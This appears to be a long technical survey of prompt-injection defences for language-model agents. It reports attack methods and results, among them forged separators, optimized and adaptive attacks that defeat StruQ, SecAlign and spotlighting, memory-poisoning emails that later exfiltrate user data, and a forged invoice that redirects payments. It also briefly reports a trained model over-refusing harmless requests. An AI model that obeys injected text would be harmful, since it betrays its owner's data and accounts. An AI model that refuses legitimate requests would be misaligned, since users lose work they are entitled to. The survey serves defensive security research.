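Hines and colleagues generated 1,000 documents that each contained an order to reply with a certain keyword. When GPT-3.5-Turbo summarized them without a defence, it followed the order more than half the time. Telling it to ignore instructions in the document made almost no difference, and delimiters cut the rate by about half. Datamarking reduced it to 3.1% and encoding to 0.0%. When the model answered questions about the documents instead, the rate was 8.0% with datamarking and 1.8% with encoding. Datamarking did not hurt performance on four standard language tests, but encoding hurt that of GPT-3.5-Turbo,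 which made mistakes in decoding. Encoding had little effect on GPT-4.

Delimiters work like the quotes around an SQL string, and an attacker who knows them can close them early. Datamarking avoids this problem if software first removes the special character from the incoming text. Diglossia similarly wrote the program's characters in one alphabet and left the user's in another.

Marking records which text is the value, as a parameterized query does, but there is no interpreter that handles the value differently. Diglossia's checker applied a fixed rule to the user's characters, while the rule against obeying marked text is another sentence in the prompt. The model may not follow that sentence, and it has to understand the marked text to do its job. All the attacks in the test were variations on one simple order, so the low rates are little evidence of how marking would do against other attacks.

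### Giving the model a second input

Chen, Piet and colleagues (2024) modelled their defence, StruQ, explicitly on prepared statements. It takes instructions and data as two separate inputs and trains the model to follow instructions only in the first.

A program in front of the model joins the instructions and the data, with reserved tokens between them as separators. It deletes any text in the data that could turn into one of these tokens. Deleting one separator can bring the characters on either side together to form another, so the program repeats the deletion until nothing changes. An attacker therefore can't insert a real separator through the data, although text that resembles one can still get through.

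The training starts with a base model, which can continue text but has not yet learned to follow instructions. Chen and colleagues took a standard collection of instructions, data and good answers, and left half of the examples unchanged. In most of the others, they added an unrelated instruction from elsewhere in the collection to the end of the data, but kept the answer to the original instruction as the correct one. About half of these altered examples also contained imitation separators and a fake answer, as if one task had finished and another had begun. A program can make the altered examples by joining existing ones, so nobody has to write attacks by hand.

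Chen and colleagues tested the StruQ defence on 208 tasks, inserting an order to print "Hacked!" into the data for each one. The strongest handwritten attack succeeded 96% of the time against undefended versions of two small models, Llama-7B and Mistral-7B. With StruQ, no handwritten attack succeeded more than 2% of the time. The quality of ordinary answers stayed the same for Llama and fell by about one percentage point for Mistral.

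StruQ did much worse against attacks optimized by computer for each task. It cut the success rate of one method, which used a second language model to write and refine the injected text, from 97% to 9% on Llama and from 100% to 36% on Mistral. Another method, which used the model's own internal calculations to find effective strings, still succeeded 58% of the time on Llama and 56% on Mistral. Chen and colleagues concluded that the training did not fully generalize to attacks tailored to a task.

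Like a parameterized query, StruQ takes instructions and data as separate inputs, with a boundary between them that data can't forge. But it then combines both inputs into one sequence of tokens, so it lacks the separate parsing step that fixes a parameterized query's operations in advance. Chen and colleagues call their interface "safe-by-design", which fits the boundary, but only training discourages the model from obeying an instruction in the data.

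### Training on the wrong answer as well

StruQ shows the model the right response to a text containing an injection, but never the wrong one. In *SecAlign*, Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024) argue that this explains much of StruQ's weakness. A classifier choosing between two labels must make one less likely when it makes the other more likely. But a language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can produce 10¹⁰⁰ different 20-token replies, so training can make the right reply more likely while hardly affecting the probability of the reply the attacker wants.

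SecAlign therefore trains on both desirable and undesirable replies. Each example consists of an input *x* that contains an injection, a desirable reply *y*₊ and an undesirable reply *y*₋. In one example, the instruction is to write a Python function. The data describes a test for prime numbers and ends by asking whether dinosaurs exist. The desirable reply is the function, and the undesirable one is a statement that dinosaurs are extinct. Both replies come from existing collections, so the method needs no human judgments about which reply is better.

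The training minimizes this quantity, averaged over the examples:

*L* = −log σ(β log [π(*y*₊|*x*) / π₀(*y*₊|*x*)] − β log [π(*y*₋|*x*) / π₀(*y*₋|*x*)])

Here π is the probability that the model in training gives a reply, and π₀ is the probability that the same model gave it before this training. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is a constant, set to 0.1. *L* gets smaller as the desirable reply becomes more likely than it was under the original model and the undesirable reply becomes less likely. The comparison discourages large changes in the model's other behaviour. This method, direct preference optimization, is also a common way to train models on people's preferences between answers.

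In an experiment with Llama-7B, StruQ lowered the average log probability of the undesirable reply to about −140, and SecAlign lowered it to about −300. Chen and colleagues then attacked two models that already followed instructions, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama3-8B-Instruct. The strongest optimized attack succeeded against the undefended models 89% and 97% of the time. StruQ reduced these rates to 27% and 45%, and SecAlign to 1% and 8%. SecAlign did not lower the quality of ordinary answers, and none of the handwritten attacks worked against it.

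SecAlign copies the same features of a parameterized query as StruQ, but uses better training. It makes the attacker's preferred reply very unlikely, but the model can still produce that reply, as it can with StruQ.

### Ranking instructions by their source

StruQ and SecAlign divide text into instructions, which the model should follow, and data, in which it should ignore any instructions. An assistant usually receives legitimate instructions from both its developer and its user, and these may conflict. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) trained a model at OpenAI to rank instructions by source. The developer's system message has the highest privilege, followed by the user's messages, the model's own outputs and finally tool results.

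A model trained this way should follow a lower-ranked instruction if it is aligned with the higher-ranked ones. For example, a chatbot that a developer has set up to sell cars should comply if a user asks it to speak Spanish, but not if the user tells it to sell a car for a dollar. The model should ignore a misaligned instruction where possible and refuse if it cannot otherwise proceed.

Wallace and colleagues made training examples for aligned and misaligned instructions. For the aligned ones, they split a request such as "write a 20 line poem in spanish" into parts, placed the parts at different levels and trained the model to answer as if it had received the whole request at once. For the misaligned ones, they trained the model to answer as if it had never seen the instructions.

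Wallace and colleagues applied this training to GPT-3.5 Turbo, and its resistance to attacks improved on every main test, by as much as 63%. Resistance also improved by up to 34% against kinds of attack they had left out of the training data, including injections in the results of tools other than the web browser. But the model became more likely to refuse some harmless requests that resembled attacks. They expected it to remain vulnerable to powerful attacks, and said they would study further whether models can become robust enough for high-stakes agents.

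The instruction hierarchy is more like an operating system's privilege levels than a parameterized query. Wallace and colleagues also compare it to an operating system, and argue that existing models carry out every instruction as if it had full control of the machine. But an operating system checks a program's rights by an exact rule, while the model has to judge whether an instruction is aligned with higher-privileged ones, and an attacker can try to influence that judgment.

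For tool results, the training comes closer to parameter binding. Wallace and colleagues treated every instruction in web pages and other tool results as misaligned and trained the model to follow none of them. This rule is simpler than their ideal, which would count a link labeled "Click here for the Philadelphia 76ers score" as an aligned instruction if the user had asked for that score.

OpenAI used the hierarchy in GPT-4o mini, and in later tests of that model the measured success rate depended heavily on the attack. In the SecAlign study, a simple order to ignore previous instructions succeeded 1% of the time. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites another study in which attacks that combined several known techniques scored 0.68 and 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1.

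Companies have since begun training their models to rank instructions by source. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the ranking to five levels and gives more weight in training to violations that override the highest levels. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) adds that even ordinary training data reinforces the ranking, because the model follows the system message in most recorded conversations.

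The better a model learns to trust privileged roles, the more influence text gains if a program gives it the wrong role. If the software around the email assistant copies a stranger's message into a user message, the training makes the model more likely to follow it. *When Context Gets Root* therefore treats correct labelling as a security requirement. A database also depends on the program to put the visitor's text in a parameter, but doing so is enough to stop the text from running as code, whereas correct labelling only makes a language model less likely to follow instructions in a stranger's text.

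### Marking data inside the model

In the defences described so far, the word "forward" has the same embedding in an instruction as in an email. Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, changed this by rotating the embedding of every data token. Let *e*(*t*) be the ordinary embedding of token *t*. The model then uses

- *e*(*t*) if *t* belongs to the instructions
- *R e*(*t*) if *t* belongs to the data

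The rotation *R* takes the numbers in the embedding two at a time and turns each pair by 90 degrees:

*R*: (*a*, *b*) → (−*b*, *a*)

For example, (3, 1) becomes (−1, 3). Every rotated embedding is at a right angle to the original, since −*ab* + *ba* = 0, so a word in the data gets a different vector from the same word in an instruction. But the rotation preserves lengths and the angles between data words. If "forward" and "send" have similar embeddings as instructions, they have equally similar embeddings as data. The model can therefore reuse much of what it has learned about words, and the rotation adds no parameters to train.

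Software outside the model decides which tokens to rotate based on where the text came from, so fake separators or role names in an email can't change whether its tokens are rotated. This assumes that the system's design fixes each token's role in advance, as in an email program that always treats messages as data.

After adding the rotation to six models, Zverev and colleagues fine-tuned them on about 52,000 ordinary examples of instructions, data and answers, with no attacks among them. They trained unmodified models on the same examples, using special tokens and a prompt to mark the data. The rotation raised the SEP separation score in every model, with gains ranging from 12.3 percentage points for Llama 2 7B to 44.1 points for Mistral 7B. Utility stayed about the same except on one measure for Mistral.

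Four tests with injections in the data gave these average success rates:

| Test | Ordinary embeddings | Rotated embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| BIPIA, text tasks | 14.7% | 4.9% |
| BIPIA, code tasks | 15.3% | 8.8% |
| StruQ, in-distribution (ID) set | 45.6% | 28.1% |
| StruQ, out-of-distribution (OOD) set | 45% | 36% |

The averages combine very different results. On the OOD set, the success rate fell from 45.3% to 7.6% for Qwen3 8B but rose from 45.3% to 50.2% for Llama 2 7B. The rates are higher than those in the StruQ study because the training here included no examples of injections, so the experiment measures the effect of the rotation alone. Developers could combine the rotation with StruQ's or SecAlign's training.

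Another experiment supports the claim that the rotation itself makes a model less likely to follow instructions in data. Zverev and colleagues used unrotated embeddings in a trained model for only the stray instructions in the data. The model then carried out those instructions almost twice as often, even though the text was identical.

ASIDE comes closest to the way a database stores a value as a different kind of object from the query's text. It marks every token through a channel that the data can't write to. But it still has no equivalent of a closed value, because training determines what the later layers do with the mark. Zverev and colleagues tested the design only on single requests and left multi-turn conversations, which agents depend on, to later research.

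### Attackers who know the defence

Most of the results so far come from static tests, in which researchers run a fixed collection of attacks against a defence, but real attackers can study a defence and adjust. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), a group that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested twelve published defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence. Some of the defences were meant to stop prompt injection and others to keep users from getting forbidden answers. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

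The twelve defenses included spotlighting, StruQ and Meta SecAlign (a later and larger version of SecAlign), but not ASIDE. Attacks on spotlighting succeeded more than 95% of the time, compared with as little as 1% for static attacks in the same setting. For Meta SecAlign, the success rate rose from 2% in the original static test to 96%. Nasr and colleagues defeated StruQ in every case they tried. They also held a competition in which more than 500 participants together found successful attacks in every scenario.

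Narisetty and colleagues describe two other studies with similar results. In one, attacks succeeded at least 80% of the time against StruQ, and 46% and 88% of the time against SecAlign on two sets of tasks. In the other, attacks succeeded up to 85–95% of the time against StruQ, SecAlign and a successor.

Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power and, in some tests, full access to the model, so their results don't estimate how often an ordinary criminal would succeed. They also warn against using their figures to rank the defences, since each defence faced a different test. The figures do show that a static test can miss nearly all of a defence's weaknesses. Training on a fixed set of attacks teaches a model to resist those attacks and others like them, but an attacker can try different ones.

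A trained defence is easier to get around if the attacker knows how it works, whereas a parameterized query stays secure even if the attacker knows it exactly.

### Injection rates of recent models

The models in these experiments were mostly small or old, and developers have since made considerable progress. Developers publish some of their test results in system cards, reports on a model's abilities and safety that accompany its release. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that the model achieved the best result yet on a prompt injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. Digital Applied (2026), a company blog, gives figures from the same card for attacks on coding agents. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of an earlier Anthropic card, describes a 19-scenario test by Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute.

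TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports results for OpenAI's models that the company added to a system card in August. The table also includes an older Claude Opus 4.5 result that Narisetty and colleagues cite.

| Model | Test | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Adaptive attacks on coding agents | 4.7% at 1 attempt, 33.6% at 10, 63.0% at 100 |
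| Claude Opus 4.6 | 19 agent scenarios | About 18% at 1 attempt |
| Claude Mythos Preview | The same 19 scenarios | 0.1% at 1 attempt, still near zero at 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Adaptive attacks on coding agents, 200 attempts per scenario | 2.09% |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | The same test as Opus 4.8 | 0.41% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Direct attacks in chat, written by an automated system | About 0.05% |

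Only figures from the same test are comparable. The GPT-5.6 figure is for attacks sent directly to the model in a chat. TechRepublic reports higher rates when the attack arrived through a tool or other outside content, as it would for the email assistant. Both companies have released newer models since these tests, and OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol.

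#### How a small rate grows

An attacker who fails can usually try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in *k* attempts is

*P*(*k*) = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

For Opus 4.5, *p* was 4.7%. The formula predicts 38% after ten attempts and 99% after a hundred, but the measured rates were 33.6% and 63.0%. The risk compounded, but more slowly than it would if the attempts were independent.

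One likely reason is that some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. Suppose Opus 4.5 never failed in 37% of scenarios and had a 7.5% chance of failing at each attempt in the other 63%. The average failure rate for a single attempt would be 4.7%, as measured. It would rise to 34% after ten attempts and 63% after a hundred, both very close to the real figures. The real scenarios may not divide so neatly, but the example shows that the average can be low even when a persistent attacker would almost always succeed in some scenarios.

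For newer models too, a 0.41% chance of success per attempt would grow to 56% over 200 independent attempts. A 0.1% chance would grow to about 10% over 100, but Mythos Preview stayed near zero, so its few failures were probably not spread evenly across attempts. A single-attempt rate is therefore a poor guide to how a model withstands persistent attackers unless the developer also reports results for repeated attempts.

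#### When a low rate is enough

Many useful protections fail some of the time. Wallace and colleagues point out that the internet already relies on spam filters and on browsers that warn about unsafe websites. Narisetty and colleagues, who argue for enforcing security outside the model, still value trained defences as one layer. Nasr and colleagues consider filters worthwhile against unsophisticated attacks, although they broke them.

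The expected damage from injections is roughly the number of attempts, times the chance that each succeeds, times the harm from each success. If a model only summarizes web pages for someone who will check the important points, a successful injection produces a bad summary. Few pages contain an attack, and at a success rate of 0.1% most people would reasonably accept the risk. Reducing the rate from 18% to 0.1% also prevents most of the harm from attackers who try once and move on. Requiring the guarantee of a parameterized query for such uses would mean giving up a helpful tool for little benefit.

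This argument is weaker when the attacker controls the number of attempts. Sending an email costs almost nothing, so a stranger can send one message to each of 100,000 people who use the same assistant, and a success rate of 0.1% would give about 100 successes. If the failures cluster around particular wordings, the attacker can test wordings on a private copy of the assistant until one works, then send that one to everyone. The measured rate would not apply to that message, because it is an average over the attacks in the test.

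A new technique, such as Edelman and colleagues' imitation of user messages, can also make an old measurement obsolete.

The harm from a successful attack depends on what the model can do. A bad summary wastes a few minutes, but if an assistant can read and send mail, one successful attack may send a stranger the whole inbox. Lowering the success rate doesn't reduce the harm from each successful attack.

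## Limiting privileges to what the authors of the inputs may ask for

A program's privileges limit the harm from any successful attack. When code and data are separate, an administrator can make those privileges very narrow. The parameterized query behind the card page can only read the `accounts` table, whatever a visitor enters. Anyone who reads the program can see this, so an administrator can give the page's database account that one permission:

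```
GRANT SELECT ON accounts TO cardpage
```

The restriction doesn't interfere with the page's work, because no input can make the page need another operation. It also limits the damage from later mistakes. If a programmer adds a query that pastes in a visitor's text, an attacker may read the whole table but can't delete it. On rain.forest.puppy's sample page, which connected as the server's administrator, the same mistake exposed everything on the server.

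Nobody can write such a list for the email assistant, because the tools it needs depend on the message it is answering. Software also can't approve a particular action by showing that the untrusted text didn't influence it. Kim and colleagues explain that in ordinary programs, the code defines which inputs reach which outputs, so a tool can trace the connections. In a model, every input can affect every output to some extent, and measuring the effect usually requires access to the model's internals, which most companies don't provide.

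Whoever sets an agent's privileges therefore has to assume that anyone whose text enters the context may direct any tool. David C describes the impact of a prompt injection as the worst that could happen from "giving an attacker direct access to those tools". This is an upper limit, since recent models ignore most injected instructions.

The tools offer no protection, because the assistant logs in as its owner. A call that a stranger caused carries the same valid credential as one that the owner wanted. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies that use agents, warns that a valid credential doesn't establish which actions are authorized, and tells security teams to verify who an agent is acting for.

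Someone who writes an agent's input can direct the agent without injecting any orders. In an example from Kim and colleagues, a user asks an agent to find the installation instructions for a program and follow them. The search returns a page from a fake repository, and the commands on the page download and run an attacker's script. The agent is doing what the user asked, so training it to ignore instructions that conflict with the user's wouldn't help. It would help to limit the agent's privileges to what the page's writer may ask for, because whoever wrote an unknown web page has no right to run commands on the user's computer.

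### A rule for several authors

David C takes from Willison and Bista the rule that when a model processes a party's text, its privileges drop to the level of that party's. David C concludes that a model reading mail from random outsiders should have no access to privileged tools.

A context usually contains text from more than one party. Let *R*(*p*) be the set of actions that party *p* may have the agent perform, and let *p*₁ to *p*ₙ be everyone who wrote part of the context. The agent may then perform only the actions in

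*A* = *R*(*p*₁) ∩ *R*(*p*₂) ∩ … ∩ *R*(*p*ₙ)

The symbol ∩ means intersection, so *A* contains the actions that all these parties may request. The agent can't be allowed more because text from *p*₂ could cause it to perform an action outside *R*(*p*₂), and *p*₂ would then have used a right it doesn't have. Only an action in every set is acceptable regardless of which party caused it. Giving the agent everyone's combined rights instead would make it a confused deputy.

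An action here includes its details, such as the recipient of a message. The owner may be happy for the assistant to reply to a colleague, but not for that colleague to have it write to somebody else. The owner also decides which actions each party may ask for. Strangers have no natural right to information from the owner's calendar, but the owner could let anyone ask for a free hour. The developer's instructions count as text from a party who may use every tool.

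Each new author can remove actions from *A* but never add any. *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* (2026) calls this property monotonic narrowing and requires it of a proposed system, in which temporary permissions can only narrow what the user has authorized. That system also assigns each field of a decision to a single source, so it needs finer tracking than a list of the authors in the context provides.

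### Biba's low-water-mark rule

Computer security had a rule of this kind long before language models. In 1977 Ken Biba proposed several policies to protect data from improper modification. Each gives programs and data an integrity label, which records how far the system trusts them.

Under the low-water-mark rule, a program's level falls to that of the least trusted data it has read. Lecture slides from Purdue University write the level of a program *s* after it reads an object *o* as

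new *i*(*s*) = min(*i*(*s*), *i*(*o*))

The program may then modify only data at or below its own level, and start only programs at or below that level. Biba proved that information can't move to a higher level under these conditions, even through a chain of programs. After the first program reads a file, its level is no higher than the file's, so it can write only to files at or below that level. The same applies at every later step, so the last file never has a higher level than the first.

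A level in Biba's model could include a set of subject areas, such as logistics or budgets, so levels did not have to lie on a single scale. The minimum of two such levels kept only the areas they had in common. If the levels are sets of permitted actions, the minimum is the intersection. The rule for agents is therefore Biba's rule with rights as levels. When the agent reads text from *p*, its permitted actions change from *A* to *A* ∩ *R*(*p*). Narisetty and colleagues also apply Biba's model to agents, and they do not allow an agent whose level untrusted data has lowered to authorize an action that requires high integrity.

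Young says in the university lecture *Modeling Integrity* that only a stricter policy of Biba's, called strict integrity, had much lasting influence. It forbids a program from reading any data less trusted than the program itself. An email assistant under that policy would keep its tools but could not open a stranger's message.

Under Biba's ring policy, by contrast, levels stay fixed and a program may read anything. The policy assumes that programs are "trusted to process inputs correctly", as the Purdue slides put it. An agent that keeps all its tools while it reads strangers' mail is in effect running under this policy. The assumption is reasonable for the card page, where the query's structure determines what happens to each input, but nobody can yet show that it holds for a language model.

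### Five tools and three authors

Suppose the email assistant has five tools, and its owner has decided what colleagues and strangers may ask it to do. The software around the model delivers each new message, so the model doesn't need a tool to open it.

| Tool | Owner | Colleague | Stranger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save a draft for the owner to review | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Read the owner's calendar | Yes | Yes | No |
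| Reply to the sender of a message | Yes | Yes | No |
| Search the owner's old mail | Yes | No | No |
| Send mail to any address | Yes | No | No |

A stranger is allowed to cause a draft because any stranger can already put text in front of the owner by sending an email, and a draft adds little to that.

The owner asks the assistant to deal with the new messages, and four texts enter the context in turn:

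| Text added | Actions its author may request | Actions still permitted |
|---|---|---|
| Owner's request | 5 | 5 |
| First colleague's message | 3 | 3 |
| Stranger's message | 1 | 1 |
| Second colleague's message | 3 | 1 |

The first colleague asks whether the owner is free on Thursday. The assistant can check the calendar and reply. If an attacker had taken over that colleague's account and ordered the assistant to forward the owner's old mail, the order would have failed, because the assistant could no longer search the mail or write to other addresses.

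The stranger asks for a meeting. Once this message is in the context, the assistant loses access to the calendar and the right to reply, and can only save a draft. When the second colleague's message arrives, the stranger's text is still in the context and may still influence the model, so the assistant can't reply to the colleague or to anyone else for the rest of the session.

Biba recognized this drawback. A program could cut itself off from files it needed merely by reading something, and the only way to recover was to restart it. The equivalent for the assistant is to start a new context for each message, containing only the owner's request and that message. The assistant is then permitted three actions for the first message, one for the second and three for the third, so both colleagues get their replies. The stranger still gets none, although most strangers who ask for a meeting mean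 no harm.

These numbers depend on knowing who wrote each text. An attacker may forge a sender's name. A colleague's genuine message may quote a stranger's, and the assistant then has to treat the whole message as the stranger's or label its parts separately. An owner may also paste a stranger's text into a request, which gives that text the owner's rights. Narisetty and colleagues call the assignment of origins the trusted base of every defence of this kind, and found it underspecified in every system they surveyed.

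The rule also limits only what the agent does next. If the assistant searches the old mail for the owner and then reads a colleague's message, the rule still allows it to reply to the colleague, and the reply could contain private mail that is already in the context. Biba's policies dealt with modification, not disclosure. To prevent the leak, the software must either also track who may read each piece of information or handle the colleague's message in a new context.

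### Restrictions that return from memory

Many assistants save information from one conversation for use in later ones, so a new context starts free of untrusted information only if the assistant loads none from memory.

*Trojan Hippo Bench* (Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks through memory on a simulated email assistant with five tools, two for reading the inbox and three for sending, replying and forwarding. The attacker sent a single email containing a hidden instruction, which the assistant saved to memory. The instruction took effect only when the user later mentioned a sensitive subject, such as tax or health. The assistant then emailed the user's words to the attacker. With Gemini 3.1 Pro and no defence, the attack still worked in 80% to 100% of trials after 100 harmless conversations, depending on the kind of memory.

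One of the defences was a low-water-mark rule with two levels, tainted and untainted. A conversation becomes tainted when the assistant reads the inbox or retrieves a tainted memory. Anything the assistant saves after that is also tainted, and it can't use the three sending tools in that conversation. The attack success rate fell to 0% in every configuration that Das and colleagues evaluated. Since the software blocks the tools, this result doesn't depend on how well the model resists manipulation. The defence still requires every label to stay with its text, and Das and colleagues leave open the case of an agent that copies tainted content into a memory labelled untainted.

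To measure how the rule affected ordinary use, they tested seven kinds of task. With the type of memory that worked best, Gemini 3.1 Pro's average success rate fell from 99% to 71%. Most of the drop came from tasks that require the assistant to read mail and then send a reply, which the rule blocked. The rule would hardly affect an owner who mainly wants reminders, but it would make the assistant of little use to one who wants help with correspondence. Saving only the user's own messages to memory kept the average at 89% and let 5% of attacks succeed, though the assistant then often failed to recall its own suggestions.

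A system with more than two levels of authority can make finer distinctions between memories. *ClawMMU* (Hu, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving tool results the lowest level, the user's messages the highest, and sources such as a teammate's instruction file a level in between. In the paper's example, a forged invoice contains an instruction to use a certain bank account for all future payments. The agent saves a summary of the invoice in its memory. Weeks later it reads the summary, which now looks like one of its own notes, and pays the attacker.

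Under ClawMMU, a memory gets the lowest authority among the inputs it was made from, which Hu and colleagues identify as Biba's low-water-mark rule. They also count the model as an input at the lowest authority level, because injected text can steer what it writes. Everything the model saves, even a summary of the owner's messages, therefore stays at that level unless the owner approves it. The agent can read such a memory but can't take the payee of a transfer from it.

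Permissions the owner gave in advance lapse in the same way. A standing permission to pay the rent each month applies only if no untrusted content has entered the context. Otherwise the owner has to approve that exact payment. If the owner reports the invoice as forged, every memory made from it loses its authority, including copies restored with an old state of the system.

ClawMMU is more permissive than the rule for authors in one respect, because it checks where the important arguments of a tool call came from but doesn't control the model's choice of tool. Hu and colleagues see no way to capture in a label how the context influenced that choice. They have not yet implemented the design, and plan to measure how often owners would have to approve an action.

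Others propose similar protection for memory. *MemLineage* (2026) attaches the label to the memory entry, so an outside source's label persists across sessions. In *PerMIT* (2026), the software makes a trusted copy of an untrusted memory only after it displays the memory to the user and the user confirms it. The untrusted original stays in place.

#### Why operating systems could ignore most reads

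Labels spread quickly under rules like these, and builders of secure operating systems had this problem long ago. Shan (2016), in *Suspicious-Taint-Based Access Control for Protecting OS from Network Attacks*, reports that a system with Biba's controls was incompatible with existing software and complex to administer. If a program becomes distrusted after using an unprotected network connection, and every read and write spreads that distrust, a very large number of processes and files end up tainted.

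Shan's solution is to ignore most of those operations. A program becomes tainted when it runs an executable file that a tainted program created or changed, or when it communicates directly with a tainted program. Reading an ordinary data file doesn't taint a program, because most data can't change what a program does. Shan protects the important exceptions, such as configuration files, by forbidding tainted programs to write to them.

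This solution relies on the separation of code from data. An operating system can distinguish an executable file from a text file, and a text editor doesn't start sending mail because of a sentence in a document. But any text a language model reads might act as an instruction, so the software can't safely ignore any of the reads. The low-water-mark rule therefore restricts an agent much more than it restricts conventional software.

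### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers developers a simpler test. Until someone can reliably detect and refuse prompt injections, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three in one session should not act without supervision by a person or some other reliable check.

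The rule is modeled on a guideline and a warning. The guideline dates from 2019 and is for Chromium, the project behind Google's Chrome browser. Willison (2025) reports in *Chromium Docs* that it tells programmers to combine at most two of three things: untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege. The warning is from Willison's *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), which says that an agent with private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate externally can let an attacker steal the data.

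Meta applies the rule to an email assistant whose user gets a message from an attacker, telling the assistant to send the attacker the inbox. Without A, the assistant reads messages only from trustworthy senders such as close friends, so it never reads the attacker's message. Without B, it has no private data to send. Without C, it can write only to trusted recipients, or a person has to check each draft first.

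The Rule of Two depends on whether an input is trustworthy, while the rule for authors depends on what each author may request. In the five-tool example, a developer who trusts colleagues could leave the assistant all five tools after a colleague's message under the Rule of Two, compared with three under the rule for authors. After a stranger's message, the developer could give up C and leave the assistant three tools instead of one: the calendar, the old mail and drafts for the owner to review. Strangers have no right to request a search of the old mail, but the search does limited harm if no information can leave.

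That makes the Rule of Two more useful for reading and summarizing. It is less strict about an assistant without B but with C, which could read a stranger's message and send mail to any address. The assistant would have no private data to leak, but the stranger could use it to send fraudulent messages in the owner's name. In *New prompt injection papers* (2025), Willison objected that Meta's diagram marked this combination as safe. Meta then changed the diagram and explained that following the rule is necessary but not sufficient.

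Meta also allows an agent to change configuration during a session. The agent might browse the web without access to private data, then lose the ability to communicate and gain access to internal systems. The low-water-mark rule would forbid that change, because an agent that has read untrusted text can't gain privileges. Meta's version blocks the theft of data, but a web page may still distort the agent's answer. Meta lists misinformation in a response among the lesser harms that its rule doesn't cover.

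Despite the objection, Willison called the Rule of Two the best practical advice available at the time. Its main advantage is that a developer only has to answer three questions, not decide the rights of everyone who might write to the agent. It suits a first review of a design. The rule for authors works better when authors have different rights, as in an office where colleagues may see one another's calendars.

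### The comparison with employees

A human assistant also reads instructions and outside text through one channel. The manager's instructions and a stranger's letter are both words on a page, and no parser keeps the letter from influencing what the assistant does. Employers still let assistants open the mail, check the calendar and reply. If people can do this work safely enough without a strict separation between instructions and data, it may seem unreasonable to take the same tools away from a language model.

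Employers limit privileges too. Saltzer and Schroeder's reservation agent can change a booking but may be unable to print the passenger list, however convincing the caller is. Customer service staff often follow a script that permits only certain requests. Many companies also require one person to enter an invoice and another to approve the payment, so that deceiving one of them isn't enough. Security researchers call this separation of duty. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) adapts it to agents by requiring at least two independent principals to support a memory before its authority can rise.

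An employee who receives an email demanding last month's financial statements can also check it through a second channel, such as by telephoning the manager who supposedly sent it. A model that works only from its context can't make that check unless its developers provide a way to ask the owner. The software also has to enforce the check, because an injection could cause the model to skip it.

Defrauding an employee takes an attacker time and may alert someone who remembers it and warns others, but a message that deceives one copy of a model may deceive every copy with the same tools.

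The comparison exposes a weakness in the strict rule. A receptionist looks up the manager's free hours for callers who have no right to see the calendar, and few employers would forbid this, because the worst likely result is only that a caller learns when the manager is busy. An owner can make the same decision about an email assistant by adding a narrow action, such as replying with one free hour, to the set that strangers may request. The same reasoning doesn't extend to searching old mail or writing to any address, because a single mistake with those tools could disclose the whole inbox.

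## Enforcing the separation outside the model

The low-water-mark rule takes tools away from an agent because any text in the context may influence which tool the model picks. Software around the model can sometimes avoid this loss by having the model choose its tools before untrusted text arrives, so that the text can't change the choice. A database similarly prepares a query before a program binds values to it.

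*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025) describes six agent designs that prevent untrusted text from triggering consequential actions, meaning those that change something outside the model or disclose information. Beurer-Kellner et al. doubt that a general-purpose agent can offer reliable guarantees with current language models, so each design deliberately rules out some tasks.

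### Six patterns

The strictest pattern is the action selector. The model reads the user's request and picks from a list of actions that a programmer wrote in advance, but it never sees the results. A shop's chatbot might only send a link to the customer's last order or open the page for changing a password. An action can have blanks for the model to fill, like a fixed SQL query with placeholders. Text in an order record can't redirect the model because the model never reads it. However, the programmer has to foresee every kind of request.

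Plan-then-execute lets the model see the results of its tool calls. The model first writes a list of calls, using only the user's request. Software then runs the list and refuses any other call. The model may use earlier results to fill in blanks in later calls, but the sequence stays fixed.

The amount of protection depends on the calls in the plan. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a computer assistant whose plan uses only two seemingly harmless commands, `find`, which searches for files, and `mv`, which moves them. If the plan does not fix their arguments, malicious instructions in a file could cause the model to find confidential documents and move them to a public network drive.

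Code-then-execute replaces the list with a program. This helps with a request such as "Notify my regular collaborators that I will be on vacation next week", where the number of messages isn't known at the start. A program can loop over the collaborators once it has found them. It can also pass untrusted text to a second model that has no tools.

Willison proposed the dual-model pattern in 2023. It gives tools to a privileged model that never reads untrusted text, and leaves that text to a quarantined model with no tools. An ordinary program, the orchestrator, runs the tools and stores untrusted results under names such as `$VAR1`. The privileged model can use a name as an argument, and the orchestrator replaces the name with the stored text when it calls the tool.

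Map-reduce applies the same idea to a collection of documents. To email a month's invoices to the accounting department, for example, the software gives each file to a separate model without tools, which may only answer whether the file is an invoice. Another model receives these answers and arranges the email. An attacker can get a hostile file counted as an invoice, as they could with a fake invoice, but the file can't affect how the software treats any other file.

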